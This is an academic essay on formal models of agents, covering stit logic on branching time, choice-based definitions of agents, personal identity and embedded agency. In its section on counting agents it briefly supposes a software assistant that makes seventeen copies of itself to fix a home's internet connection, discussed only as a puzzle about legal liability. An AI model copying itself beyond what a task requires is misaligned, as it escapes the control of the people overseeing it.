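# Agents as Sequences of Choices Over Time: Formal Models and Their Relation to Embedded Agency

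## What it means to describe an agent by its choices

An agent is something that acts. People are the standard example, but depending on the field, the word also covers animals, firms, committees and computer programs. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists all build formal models of agents, and they have to decide what in each model counts as the agent.

An agent can be described by its choices, as well as in the more obvious way, as a physical body that persists through time and does things. At certain points, events can go more than one way, and which way they go is up to the agent. A list of what the agent chose at each of those points, in order, describes the agent without mentioning a body. The written score of a chess game describes its players this way. White is a series of moves, and a reader can study them without learning whether they came from one person,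 a committee or a computer.

### Bodies and choices

The body-based picture is the everyday one, and it is also very influential in the philosophy of action. Donald Davidson, whose essays from 1963 onwards shaped the modern debate, took an action to be an event, specifically a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs and desires both cause and explain. "We never do more than move our bodies," he wrote; "the rest is up to nature." In an example of his that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. For Davidson, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are three descriptions of one movement, even though the person doesn't mean to alert the burglar.

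Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, complained that on this picture the agent is "a wart on the skin of an action". Belnap was one of the founders of stit theory, the logic of "seeing to it that", which describes what an agent brings about by its choice at a given moment. Part of his objection was that people constantly put sentences about action inside larger sentences, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "Mary demanded that Jones butter it". Making sense of refraining requires negation, and one can negate a sentence but not an event. Belnap found an early version of his approach in Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as doing so that something is, or is not, the case. Stit theory also drew on Åqvist's proposal in the 1970s to represent agency on a tree. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used such trees in 1944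 to lay out a game move by move, with a fork wherever a player has to choose.

### Where the body is a poor guide

Omissions are the clearest difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a university whose teachers are angry about budget cuts. Mary wears a T-shirt with a slogan, Terry writes to the local paper, and Larry stays away from the department's holiday party. All three are protesting, but no particular movement of Larry's is his protest. Nor does his protest seem to be whatever he did instead, such as going to a bar, since he could have made the same point by sleeping through the party. *Reconstructing Agency from Choice* (Murakami 2023) adds the cases of silence in a conversation and of an authority that knows a drug may do harm but does not cancel its approval. In the drug case, it is hard even to say whose body should have moved.

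A description by choices treats all of these alike. Larry could go to the party or stay away, and he chose to stay away, perhaps hours before it began. Defenders of Davidson's picture have two replies. Clarke holds that an intention can explain why something did not happen, much as it explains a movement, and Payton argues that omissions are events after all. Sartorio objects to the first reply that the best explanation of an omission is often another omission: someone fails to help a friend move house because he never formed the intention to help. Omissions therefore do not refute the body-based picture, but its defenders need extra arguments to account for them. Omissions also raise a problem for a theory of choices. Larry did not fly over the moon that evening either, so the theory needs a rule for which alternatives were open to him.

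Tools and groups also blur the edges of the body. A trained musician plays as though instrument and body were one thing, and a commuter crosses town on a railway she neither owns nor controls. Nakayama, whose work Murakami discusses, starts from "atomic" agents, which have no smaller agents as spatial parts. He adds a tool to an atomic agent for as long as the agent is using it, and he counts several agents acting jointly as one further agent. Murakami doubts that there need be any atomic agents, because the parts of such a system can depend on one another in circles, and therefore takes choice as the basic notion and defines an agent as a series of choices. Corporations are a long-standing legal example of this kind of agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a corporation makes contracts and is held responsible for wrongs as a single actor, even after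 all its members and assets have changed.

The difficulty is greatest for software. *Toward Formalizing Teleportation of Pedagogical Artificial Agents* (2018) was an early attempt to formalize teaching programs that persist across several embodiments. With large language models, movement between machines has become routine. A server in New York may process the first step of a conversation, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while each also handles many other conversations. The relation between servers and conversations is therefore many-to-many, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, which reviews what other than hardware might count as the individual. One candidate is the model itself, the abstract function that its architecture and numerical weights define. Another is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever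 hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers an entity bound to the conversation's thread of memory, which can survive even if the provider switches models partway through.

None of these proposals defines an agent by its choices, which makes their disagreement instructive. A definition that leaves out the hardware needs something else to connect the steps. Birch thinks nothing connects them adequately, because the only links between one step and the next are the transcript and the use of the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the internal results a model computes for earlier words feed directly into its processing of later ones. They consider this a much richer link than a transcript, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

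Agents that can copy themselves are hard to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a software assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. Their test is whether the copies share goals, which they illustrate with human twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But the law does better to treat them as one if both are content as long as either gets what she wants, because punishing only one would then deter neither. The test suits its purpose, which is assigning legal liability. It does not settle which of two copies is the original, or how much an agent can change before it is a different one, and Arbel and colleagues leave both problems open.

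A person whose body persists may still fail to act as one agent over a year if each week she undoes what she began the week before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman held that intentions about the future serve to prevent this. An intention to take a holiday in Daytona Beach settles where to go and lets the person make further plans, such as booking a hotel, but only if she doesn't keep reopening the question. A persisting body is therefore not enough to join choices into the kind of agency that carries out plans, whether or not it is necessary.

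Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that calling something an agent is a modelling decision, which should be judged by how well the model predicts. His first example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it with feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees it as pursuing goals, and a cognitive scientist may deny that it is an agent at all. Describing an agent by its choices, without a body, is also a modelling decision, and it leaves some information out. In their survey *Action Theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) distinguish logics that identify an action with its result, including stit theory, from logics that also represent the means by which the agent gets the result. The first kind is enough for working out whether the light is on because of Jones,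 but explaining how Jones did it requires the second.

### A student, two moments and three histories

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A student can sign up for a course or decline, and the point where she decides is called m0. If she declines, the example ends. If she signs up, she reaches a second point, m1, where she attends or stays home.

Picture this as a tree that grows upward from m0. The trunk forks at once. One branch, for declining, runs to its tip without forking again. The other, for signing up, leads to m1 and forks there into attending and staying home. There are three ways to travel from the bottom of the tree to a tip:

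- h1: she signs up and attends.
- h2: she signs up and stays home.
- h3: she declines.

Each of the points m0 and m1 is a *moment*. A moment has one past and possibly several futures. At m1 the student has already signed up and can't change that, but she can still either attend or stay home. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, including the future, whereas in ordinary English a person's history stops at the present. The histories h1 and h2 are the same up to m1 and diverge there. A *record* is the finite sequence of the agent's actions and what it has received from its surroundings up to now. Papers on artificial intelligence often call a record a history too.

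An agent's *menu* at a moment is the set of alternatives open to it, and to choose is to take one of them. The student's choice at m0 need not settle everything that happens later. If she signs up, she rules out h3 but leaves both h1 and h2 possible.

Judged at m0, h1 is worth 1 to her, h2 is worth -1 and h3 is worth 0. She would most like to sign up and attend, and she would rather decline than sign up and stay home. Whether signing up is a good idea therefore depends on what she will do at m1. These are her values at m0, and she may weigh attending and staying home differently once she gets to m1. Later sections derive and use these numbers.

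A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible record. If the student leaves nothing to chance, she has four policies, since she can combine either action at m0 with either action at m1. Two of the four begin with declining, and both lead to h3. They differ only in what she would have done at m1, which she never reaches under either policy. A policy thus contains information that the history it produces does not, so identifying an agent with the rule it was following is different from identifying it with what it did.

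### Agents outside their world and inside it

Economists and computer scientists often put the student's situation into another form, a *decision process*, which runs in numbered steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives a *percept*, which is an observation and sometimes a reward. For example, the student sends in a form and gets a confirmation, then attends the following week and hears a lecture. Each action can depend on the entire record up to that step, and each percept can depend on that record and the latest action. The agent is defined as whatever turns records into actions, without reference to a body.

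This format assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the assumption by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can think about it without thinking about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She is made of the same matter as her surroundings, and her decision is another fact about that world.

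A model of Alexei's kind is *dualistic* because the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Emmy is an *embedded agent*. She is part of the world she models and acts on, and her reasoning is itself a process in that world. Embedding makes it hard even to define what it means to choose the better of two actions, since the agent will only ever take one of them. It also raises the problem of copies again. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy should reason as though her decision also controls the actions of a second Emmy who runs the same program and has had the same experiences. The answer depends on what she counts as part of herself.

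Real students are in Emmy's position. A night without sleep can change what the student does at m1 by changing her, even if the lecture hall stays the same. The definition of an agent can omit the body, but the body is still part of the world, so in an embedded model the agent has to reason about it.

These models differ, but building any of them requires answering three questions. What counts as a single choice, if staying in bed can be one as much as walking to the lecture hall can? What makes the student who signed up at m0 and the student who wakes up at m1 the same agent, if the definition cannot appeal to their shared body? And what happens when choices conflict, either because someone else's choice at the same moment interferes or because the student at m1 no longer wants what she planned at m0?

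## Choices on a tree of possible histories

In stit theory, a single choice is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made it. This relies on a tree like the student's, so the theory starts with an exact definition of such trees.

### Moments, histories and truth

A *branching-time frame* is a non-empty set of moments with an order that determines which moments come before others. The order can branch towards the future but never towards the past. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) rule out branching towards the past by requiring that if moments w1 and w2 both come before w3, then either they are the same moment or one comes before the other.

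A history is a maximal chain in this order, which means that of any two moments on it, one comes before the other, and that no further moment could be added without breaking this property. The definition allows continuous histories, although computer scientists who use the theory usually assume that each moment on a history has a next one.

At m0, "the student will attend" is true on h1 and false on h2 and h3, so it has no truth value at m0 alone. Stit theory therefore evaluates every sentence at a pair of a moment and a history through it, such as m0/h1. A sentence is *settled* at a moment if it is true there on every history through that moment. Logicians write □φ for "φ is settled" and ◇φ for "φ is true on at least one history through this moment". At m1 it is settled that the student is enrolled, but not whether she will attend.

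The trees are older than the theory of choice built on them. Saul Kripke suggested a branching order of moments to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958, Prior developed the idea in a 1967 book, and Richmond Thomason made its semantics precise in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action*, Brian Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account of action in 1969. The lecture slides *Logics of agency* (2018) point out that Franz von Kutschera had models with both a tree and choices by 1986. Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the term "stit" in 1988. John Horty then developed the theory of ability and obligation on such trees, and Ming Xu supplied much of its proof theory.

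### The menu at a moment

An agent's menu at a moment is a partition of the histories through that moment into nonempty cells, with each history in exactly one cell. The student's menu at m0 has the cells {h1, h2} for signing up and {h3} for declining. Her menu at m1 has the cells {h1} and {h2}. If she has nothing to decide at some moment, her menu there has a single cell containing every history through it. With several agents, the theory also requires their menus to be independent, which matters for conflicts between simultaneous choices.

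A cell usually contains many histories. Someone who butters toast rules out the histories in which it stays unbuttered but leaves most of the future open. *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018) describes a cell as a set of histories that the agent cannot distinguish by what she does at that moment. This inability does not depend on her knowledge, since the student may be able to describe h1 and h2 in detail and still be unable to select one of them at m0.

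A choice also cannot separate histories that have not yet divided. If two histories both pass through some moment after the choice, they must lie in the same cell when the choice is made. For example, h1 and h2 both pass through m1, so they must share a cell at m0.

Without this rule, the menu at m0 could be {h1}, {h2} and {h3}. The student could choose {h1}, which excludes staying home, and then reach m1, where staying home is still possible. The rule also means that a moment determines every choice the agent made on the way to it. For example, all the histories through m1 lie in one cell at m0, so if the student is at m1, she must have signed up. In *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), where the models consist of points and relations, this rule makes the models tree-like.

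### Three ways of seeing to it

The simplest operator is the *Chellas stit*, written [i]φ for "agent i sees to it that φ". The formula [i]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history in the cell that contains h, which means that the agent's present choice guarantees φ.

By signing up at m0, the student sees to it that she will be enrolled, because she will be enrolled on both h1 and h2. She does not see to it that she will attend, because she does not attend on h2, which is in the same cell as h1. This holds even if h1 comes about and she does attend, because signing up did not guarantee that she would.

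These sentences need the word "will". Ciuni and Lorini explain in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic* that a stit language without tenses cannot express a gap in time between a choice and its outcome. With a future operator F, "she sees to it that she will be enrolled" becomes [i]F(enrolled).

Under the Chellas stit, an agent sees to everything that is settled, even that two and two make four, because whatever is settled is true on every history in her cell. This makes the operator convenient for technical work but a poor match for how people ordinarily talk about doing things. The *deliberative stit* avoids this by adding a second condition. It is true at m/h if the agent's choice guarantees φ and φ is false on some other history through m, which means that φ was not already settled. The student deliberatively sees to it that she will be enrolled, since on h3 she will not be. The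 name is slightly misleading, because the operator doesn't require the agent to deliberate.

Under the deliberative stit, an agent refrains from seeing to φ when she sees to it that she does not see to φ. Whether she sees to φ is the same throughout a cell, so she refrains exactly when she does not see to φ but would have done so by choosing another available cell. On h3, the student refrains from enrolling. She does not refrain at m0 from seeing to it that she attends, because no choice at m0 would have guaranteed this.

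Larry, who stayed away from his department's party in protest, fits the same pattern. He refrained from going to the party but did not refrain from flying over the moon, because only the party was an option for him. Applying this rule for omissions requires knowing the agent's options, and the logic does not provide a way to determine them. It does imply that refraining from refraining is the same as doing. Herzig and colleagues note that this equivalence also holds for the achievement stit, provided that the agent never makes infinitely many real choices in a finite period.

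Belnap and Perloff's original operator of 1988, the *achievement stit*, credits an agent with a present result of a past choice. It needs a way to compare histories at the same clock time, so its models group moments into *instants*. Each history passes through each instant exactly once, and the instants come in the same order on every history. The achievement stit of φ is true at m/h if there is an earlier "witness" moment on h that meets two conditions:

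- φ is true at the instant of m on every history in the cell the agent chose at the witness moment.
- φ is false at that instant on some other history through the witness moment.

At m1 the student has achieved being enrolled. The witness is m0, because her choice there guaranteed her enrollment at the time of m1, and on h3 she is not enrolled at that time. *Logics of agency* uses a scene adapted from *Moby-Dick*, in which Ishmael may board the ship himself or may stay on the wharf, where Queequeg can knock him out and drag him aboard. Ishmael ends up sailing in both cases, but this is his achievement only if he boards the ship himself.

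The three operators come apart at m1, if the student is about to attend:

| Sentence, judged at m1/h1 | Chellas | Deliberative | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is enrolled | yes | no | yes |
| She will attend | yes | yes | no |
| Two and two make four | yes | no | no |

Her enrolment is settled at m1, so it is no longer a matter for deliberation. Because her attendance is still open at m1, it becomes an achievement only later, when she is sitting in the lecture hall, with m1 as the witness.

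### Strategies

On a natural definition of ability, an agent can see to φ at a moment if she sees to it on at least one history through that moment, written ◇[i]φ. By this definition, the student can see to it at m0 that she will be enrolled. She cannot see to it that she will attend, because neither of her choices at m0, {h1, h2} or {h3}, guarantees it. Yet she could attend by signing up and then going, and nothing outside her control would prevent this.

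A *strategy* covers more than one moment. It assigns to each moment in some set one cell of the agent's menu there, and it admits the histories that stay within the assigned cell at every such moment. The strategy that secures attendance is:

- at m0, choose {h1, h2};
- at m1, choose {h1}.

This strategy admits only h1. At a given moment, an agent has the *strategic ability* to bring about φ if some strategy open to her from then on admits at least one history and φ is true on every history it admits. The student therefore has the strategic ability at m0 to attend, although no single choice at m0 guarantees that she will. Horty introduced this notion and an operator for what an agent's current strategy ensures. Belnap and Perloff had a backward-looking version, which attributes a present result to a series of past choices.

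Strategies resemble the policies of the previous section, but they can omit some moments. In the *Moby-Dick* example, one joint strategy for the two men has Ishmael stay on the wharf and walk away while Queequeg drags him aboard. It has no entry for the moment Ishmael would have reached by boarding. The student has four policies. If strategies need entries only for moments that they leave reachable, she has three strategies, because declining requires no decision about m1.

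Having a strategy is also different from having made the choices in it. At m0 the student can choose only {h1, h2}, the cell that contains both her best history and her worst. The choice that excludes the worst comes at m1, and the definition does not ensure that she will make it.

### Axioms, completeness and complexity

For one agent and no tenses, the logic of the Chellas stit is short. Both □ and [i] obey the system that modal logicians call S5. For [i], this amounts to four principles:

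- If the agent sees to it that φ implies ψ, and sees to it that φ, then she sees to it that ψ.
- If she sees to it that φ, then φ is true.
- If she sees to it that φ, then she sees to it that she sees to it.
- If she does not see to it that φ, then she sees to it that she does not.

The last two axioms hold because the agent's choice cell is the same at every history in it. Another axiom, □φ → [i]φ, connects the operators, so the agent sees to whatever is settled. The rules of inference are modus ponens and the rule that any theorem is settled. The deliberative stit needs no axioms of its own, because it is equivalent to [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. A system with more than one agent also needs an axiom for the independence of their choices.

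Xu proved that these axioms are *complete*, meaning that they suffice to derive every formula that is true at every moment-history pair in every model. He also gave a complete system for the achievement stit with one agent. Balbiani and colleagues determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable (true somewhere in some model). For one agent, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. For two or more agents, it is NEXPTIME-complete, which is provably harder.

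These results depend little on the tree. Formulas without tenses cannot refer to later moments, so they cannot distinguish models that obey the rule about undivided histories from models that break it. Balbiani and colleagues leave that rule out of their definition, and for two or more agents they replace the tree with a plain set of points and one equivalence relation per agent. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) also uses sets of points, with each agent's choices subdividing the possibilities, to prove that its systems for obligation are complete.

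Adding tenses reintroduces the tree and makes the logic harder. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives a complete and decidable system with operators for "next" and "until". Its models consist of a set of histories, each with stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two histories share a moment at a given stage if they have been in the same states at every earlier stage. The paper solved a problem that Ciuni and Lorini had raised.

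The result does not cover the original trees, though. In those trees every maximal chain is a history, whereas Rong and Ding's models may contain only some of the chains. Suppose that each day the student can either sign up or wait. A full tree includes the history in which she waits for ever, but a model with selected histories may omit it. If it does, it is settled from the start that she will eventually sign up, even though she is free to wait on every day. The strategy of always waiting then admits no history.

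Rong and Ding leave a complete axiom system for the full discrete trees to future work, and they do not settle which of the two logics is better for reasoning about duties. They report that Boudou and Lorini had already shown satisfiability to be 2-EXPTIME-complete for a closely related logic on the full trees, so the worst cases take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Logics of agency* lists satisfiability as undecidable for a logic of strategies and groups. Strategic ability is easy to check in the student's tree, but no general procedure can decide whether a formula in the full multi-agent language is satisfiable.

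### Results without actions

Stit theory is often criticized for leaving out the means by which an agent gets a result. Its founders left them out deliberately. *In the realm of agents*, by Belnap and Perloff, lists the avoidance of "the reification of actions" among its simplifications. The cell {h1, h2} represents signing up, but the model doesn't include how the agent signs up, such as by filling in a form.

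The omission becomes a problem when the model also has to represent what an agent knows. Suppose the lecture is in either the left-hand or the right-hand hall, and the student does not know which. She might be at either of two moments, one for each possibility. At each moment, one of her choices guarantees that she will attend, so she knows that she is able to see to it in the sense defined above. In the ordinary sense, however, she does not know how to get to the lecture, because no single action, such as turning left, works at both moments. Choices alone cannot express this, since a choice is a set of histories through one moment, and a choice at one of these moments is therefore never identical to a choice at the other.

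Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, respond by adding *action types*, kinds of action that an agent can perform at different moments. The student is then able, in the stronger sense, to attend if there is an action type open to her that she knows will get her there. Xu, in *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, extends the language with particular actions and sets of them.

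Researchers disagree about whether stit theory needs such additions. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, accept that Horty and Pacuit's semantics solves the puzzles about knowledge that motivated it, but they object to its technical drawbacks and to the claim that types are indispensable. *Doing without action types* (2021) goes further and argues that a standard combination of stit and knowledge can simulate the type-based analyses of ability. If that is right, action types are convenient but not necessary for this purpose, and the objection to stit theory does not show that a choice must be more than a set of histories.

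It does show that the menu of choices is not enough on its own, since both sides add something that relates what an agent does at one moment to what she might be doing at another, either types or her knowledge. Neither approach describes an action's internal steps. To describe those, Herzig and colleagues use dynamic logic, which treats actions like computer programs. In their example, felling a tree is the program "while the tree is standing, chop".

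### An open future

The other objection is that the theory presupposes an open future. If the world is deterministic and the tree represents what can really happen, then the tree is a single line. Each menu has one cell, which contains the only history. The Chellas stit becomes trivial, because an agent sees to everything that is true, and the deliberative stit is never true. No one ever refrains from anything or achieves anything either. Philosophers who think that people can act freely in a deterministic world will find this unacceptable.

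Some defenders accept the consequence. Libertarians about free will hold that an action is not up to the agent if events beyond her control had already settled it, and the deliberative stit expresses that view precisely. These defenders still need to explain ordinary predictions, since at m0 there is no fact about which history is the student's. Belnap and Mitchell Green argued in 1994 that singling out one history as the real future amounts to denying indeterminism. Others consider such a "thin red line" through the tree logically consistent, and the disagreement is now mainly about metaphysics.

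A reply with fewer commitments is to stop assuming that the tree represents what can really happen. The truth conditions require only a set of histories and a partition at each moment, and do not specify what makes a history possible. A tree can represent the courses of events that a coarse description leaves open, or the runs that a computer system's specification allows. Such a tree can branch even if the underlying physics does not, and the definitions, the axioms and the student's strategy still apply to it.

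The drawback of this reply is that "she could have done otherwise" means only that the model contains an alternative, and someone has to justify including it. A modeller who describes the student from outside can do this easily enough, but it is much harder for an embedded agent like Emmy, who has to work out her own options.

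## Defining an agent as a series of choices

A standard stit model starts with a list of agents and assigns each of them a menu at every moment. The name "the student" therefore appears at both m0 and m1, with no need to explain what makes the person who wakes up at m1 the same person who signed up at m0. Murakami instead starts with menus that aren't assigned to anyone and defines agents in terms of them.

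### Choice frames

Murakami starts from a branching-time frame, a set T of moments with a tree order <, and adds these definitions:

- A *choice* at a moment m is a partition of the pairs that consist of m and a history through it.
- A *choice set* at m is any set of choices at m, including the empty set.
- A *choice frame* is a triple ⟨T, <, C⟩, where C contains the choice sets of all the moments.
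- An *agent* is a series of choices along a history.
- A *fragment* of an agent is a series of choices along an unbroken stretch of a history.

Her "choice" is an entire menu, whereas stit theorists use the word for one cell of a menu. The difference matters as soon as one applies the definitions to the student:

| History | Menus she meets | Cells she takes |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | those at m0 and m1 | {h1, h2}, then {h1} |
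| h2 | those at m0 and m1 | {h1, h2}, then {h2} |
| h3 | the one at m0 | {h3} |

Taken literally, the definition gives h1 and h2 the same series, since the same two menus lie along both histories, even though the student goes to the lecture on one history and stays in bed on the other. Murakami clearly means them to be two agents, because she holds that whoever would have acted differently is a different agent. The definition does give two agents if the history counts as part of the agent. A history lies in exactly one cell of each menu along it, so a series of menus and a history together fix a series of cells.

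On this reading, the example contains three agents. The student of h1 and the student of h2 share the fragment in which they sign up, then separate at m1. The student of h3 faces the same menu at m0 but takes the other cell, so she shares only earlier choices with them, such as applying to the university. This reading also implies that nobody can point to a whole agent who still has choices to make. Just before m1, the student who has signed up is a fragment of two agents, and no fact yet determines which of them she is.

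Murakami's definitions, which she calls a sketch, allow more menus than stit theory does. Three histories can be partitioned in five ways. In stit theory, a choice cannot separate histories that have not yet divided, so only two of these partitions are possible menus at m0. Murakami's frames permit all five, although she could add the stit rule without changing her definition of an agent.

Murakami applies that definition to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body, and the two people who wake up both seem to remember the original person's life. For Murakami, the operation creates two agents with an identical initial fragment. David Lewis had proposed something similar, though his persons consist of stages of a life rather than choices. As Parfit explains, Lewis held that the case involves two persons who overlap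 because they share their stages before the division.

Murakami does not discuss one difference between division and the student's case. The student of h1 and the student of h2 can never meet, because at most one of their histories comes about, whereas the two patients wake up in the same world and could meet. A choice frame can represent the patients only as two series along a single history, with one menu at each moment before the operation and two at each moment after it.

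### Menus without owners

The definition's main difficulty is that, once a moment can have several menus, it does not exclude series that combine different people's menus. Suppose a friend of the student also has a menu at m0 and another at m1. Each moment then has two menus, neither labeled with its owner. Taking one menu from each moment gives four possible series. One is the student, another is the friend, and the other two start with one person and continue with the other. Over ten moments, the two people's menus give 1,024 series, only two of which follow the same person throughout.

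One response is to accept all of them as agents. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar pluralism about agents at a single time in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. He thinks there are vastly more agents than people suppose, and that which ones deserve attention depends on our purposes in calling things rational or irrational. Extended over time, this view would count a hybrid as an agent, but one that nobody has any reason to track. A university that wants its course fee tracks the series that runs from the student's signature to her later decisions about her money. The view is coherent, but it relies on the university's purposes, rather than the choices themselves, to pick out the student.

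### "I should have declined"

On h2, the student lies in bed and thinks, "I should have declined." The thought is reasonable, since declining was worth 0 to her and signing up and then staying home was worth -1. But on Murakami's definition, "I" refers to the agent on h2, and the one who declined is a different agent, on h3. Murakami illustrates the problem with the sentence "Hanna should have left the heavy shoes home", which seems to be about two Hannas.

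She replies that there are two ways to identify an agent. In the causal order, an agent is a series of choices on one history. In the order of reasons, where people justify and criticize what they do, they treat several of these causal agents as one person. Physical continuity narrows the candidates to agents that share fragments. A person then determines which of them count as "I", but her determination matters only if the people around her share it. The student in bed can therefore compare herself with the student who declined, because the two share a past and everyone she knows would treat them as the same person.

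This makes sense of regret, but it relies mostly on the community to determine which series belong to the same person. Shared fragments can do little to determine this because of the hybrids. The series that begins with the student's menu at m0 and continues with the friend's at m1 shares one fragment with the student and another with the friend, so a chain of shared fragments connects two different people. To keep them separate, either the community must exclude the hybrids or the frame needs names after all.

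A simpler reply, that all three students face the same menu at m0, accounts for some regrets. "I should have declined" can mean that the menu had a better cell than the one containing the speaker's history, which doesn't require the speaker to exist on h3. The stit account of refraining also needs only the menu. The reply fails for a thought such as "If I had declined, I would be enjoying this morning", because that thought concerns someone's later life on h3, and the thinker has to regard that person as herself.

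### Agents inside agents

Murakami also states in the introduction that agents can contain one another in cycles, and that two agents are the same if there is a *bisimulation* between their components. A bisimulation pairs the states of two systems so that, from any two paired states, each system can match any step the other takes, and the resulting states are also paired. For example, one lamp might have a single state, "on", which always leads back to itself, while a second lamp alternates for ever between two states and is on in both. Pairing the first lamp's state with each of the second lamp's states gives a bisimulation, so the lamps are the same by this standard.

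The method suits cycles. If firm A's only component is firm B, and B's only component is A, then comparing A's components with those of another firm means examining B, which means examining A again. A bisimulation avoids this endless loop because it requires only a pairing that holds at every step. However, it treats any two things with the same pattern as identical. Two students at different universities who met matching menus and took matching cells would count as one agent unless the criterion also included their location. Murakami's formal definitions include neither the cycles nor the criterion, since agents in them have no components.

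*A Four-dimensionalist Theory of Actions and Agents* (Nakayama, 2023) does give agents components. Nakayama revises the theory whose indivisible "atomic" agents Murakami rejects, because he found its account of joint action insufficient. In the new theory, agents and actions extend through time as well as space, and an action is an event that has an agent. A tool is still part of the agent while in use, so when John butters toast with a knife, the agent of the buttering is John plus the knife. The buttering contains a smaller action, using the knife, whose agent is John alone. Likewise, when a violinist and a pianist play Beethoven's "Spring" Sonata, the agent is a group that includes both instruments, and each player with an instrument performs part of the whole action.

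Nakayama's axioms require every agent to contain an atomic agent. They also rule out cycles of parts, because under them, two things that are parts of each other are the same thing. Murakami's cycles would therefore need some relation other than parthood, such as dependence. Nakayama treats a person as that person's whole life, and different temporal parts of the life are the agents of different actions. Actions at different times, such as John's breakfasts, belong together because they belong to the same person. Nakayama's theory is more exact than Murakami's about tools and groups, but it relies on the persisting person that she wants to define. Nakayama also says that his axioms state only a necessary condition for agency.

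### Successive selves

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, contrasts most people's belief that any future person must be either themselves or someone else with a view on which identity over time consists of other, more specific facts. He describes those facts using two relations, which are defined in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019). Two people at different times are psychologically *connected* if their psychologies are similar enough and the later one depends on the earlier in the right way. They are *continuous* if a chain of such connections links them. A woman of seventy is continuous with herself at twenty, but she may have few direct connections left to that earlier self. Parfit thinks connectedness matters more, and since it comes in degrees, he can describe a life as containing successive selves.

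The best argument for this view is the case of division. Each of the two patients is related to the original person as a patient would be after an ordinary operation, and neither lacks anything that matters in survival. Yet the original person cannot be identical to both, because they are two people. So what matters in survival is a relation that can hold between one person and two later ones, rather than identity.

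Connectedness would also solve the problem of the hybrids. The student's state of mind at m1 depends on her state of mind at m0 in a way that her friend's does not, so her two choices belong together. But this solution joins choices by the psychology behind them, so choice is no longer the only basic notion. Murakami wants to avoid this, and says that each successive self forms itself by its series of choices.

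It is hard to say where one successive self ends and the next begins. In Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman is a socialist who expects to lose his ideals as he ages. If he and his older self regard each other as different selves, the boundary is clear. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, changes the example so that the ideals fade over many years. In middle age, the nobleman still supports some of the projects of his youth and expects to keep some of his present ones, although the young man and the old man have nothing in common. His life then does not divide into separate selves. Parfit can reply that connectedness was always a matter of degree and that any boundary is partly up to us. But this doesn't help the middle-aged man decide whether a project from his youth is still his.

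Another reply to Parfit is that, whatever the deep facts are, a person with conflicting motives has to settle the conflict to do anything, which gives her a practical reason to act as one agent. The argument applies both at a single moment and over longer periods, since most projects take time. It also makes the body relevant again, since the student must resolve her conflict partly because she cannot send one body to the lecture and keep another in bed.

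### Starting from a single moment

If no relation between choices matters, one option is to do without any. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends this option for judging whether people are rational. He argues that people do not owe their past selves any consistency that they do not also owe to others. He tests this view by comparing Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours, with a conference in Frankfurt where physicists defend a dozen different interpretations. Frank seems irrational and the conference does not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists at the conference can rationally hold different beliefs because they have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too. Two people who shared Frank's evidence would also have to agree.

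Hedden's position combines two theses. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The second, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. The past still matters, but only through its effects on your present state of mind.

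His main argument uses another case of division. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Lefty then learns something new. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for revising beliefs, your new probability for H after learning E should equal your old probability for H given E, or P1(H) = P0(H | E). To apply this rule to Lefty, one must know whether Pre's probabilities were Lefty's, but philosophers disagree about whether Lefty is Pre. Hedden thinks it absurd that Lefty should have to wait for them to agree before revising her beliefs, since her present evidence is enough to determine what she should believe.

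One could replace identity in the rule with Parfit's psychological relation, which holds between Pre and both duplicates. Hedden answers that the relation comes in degrees, and no one has shown how a probability rule could reflect them. He also asks why psychological continuity with someone should bear on what is true about quantum mechanics, when it is not evidence on the subject.

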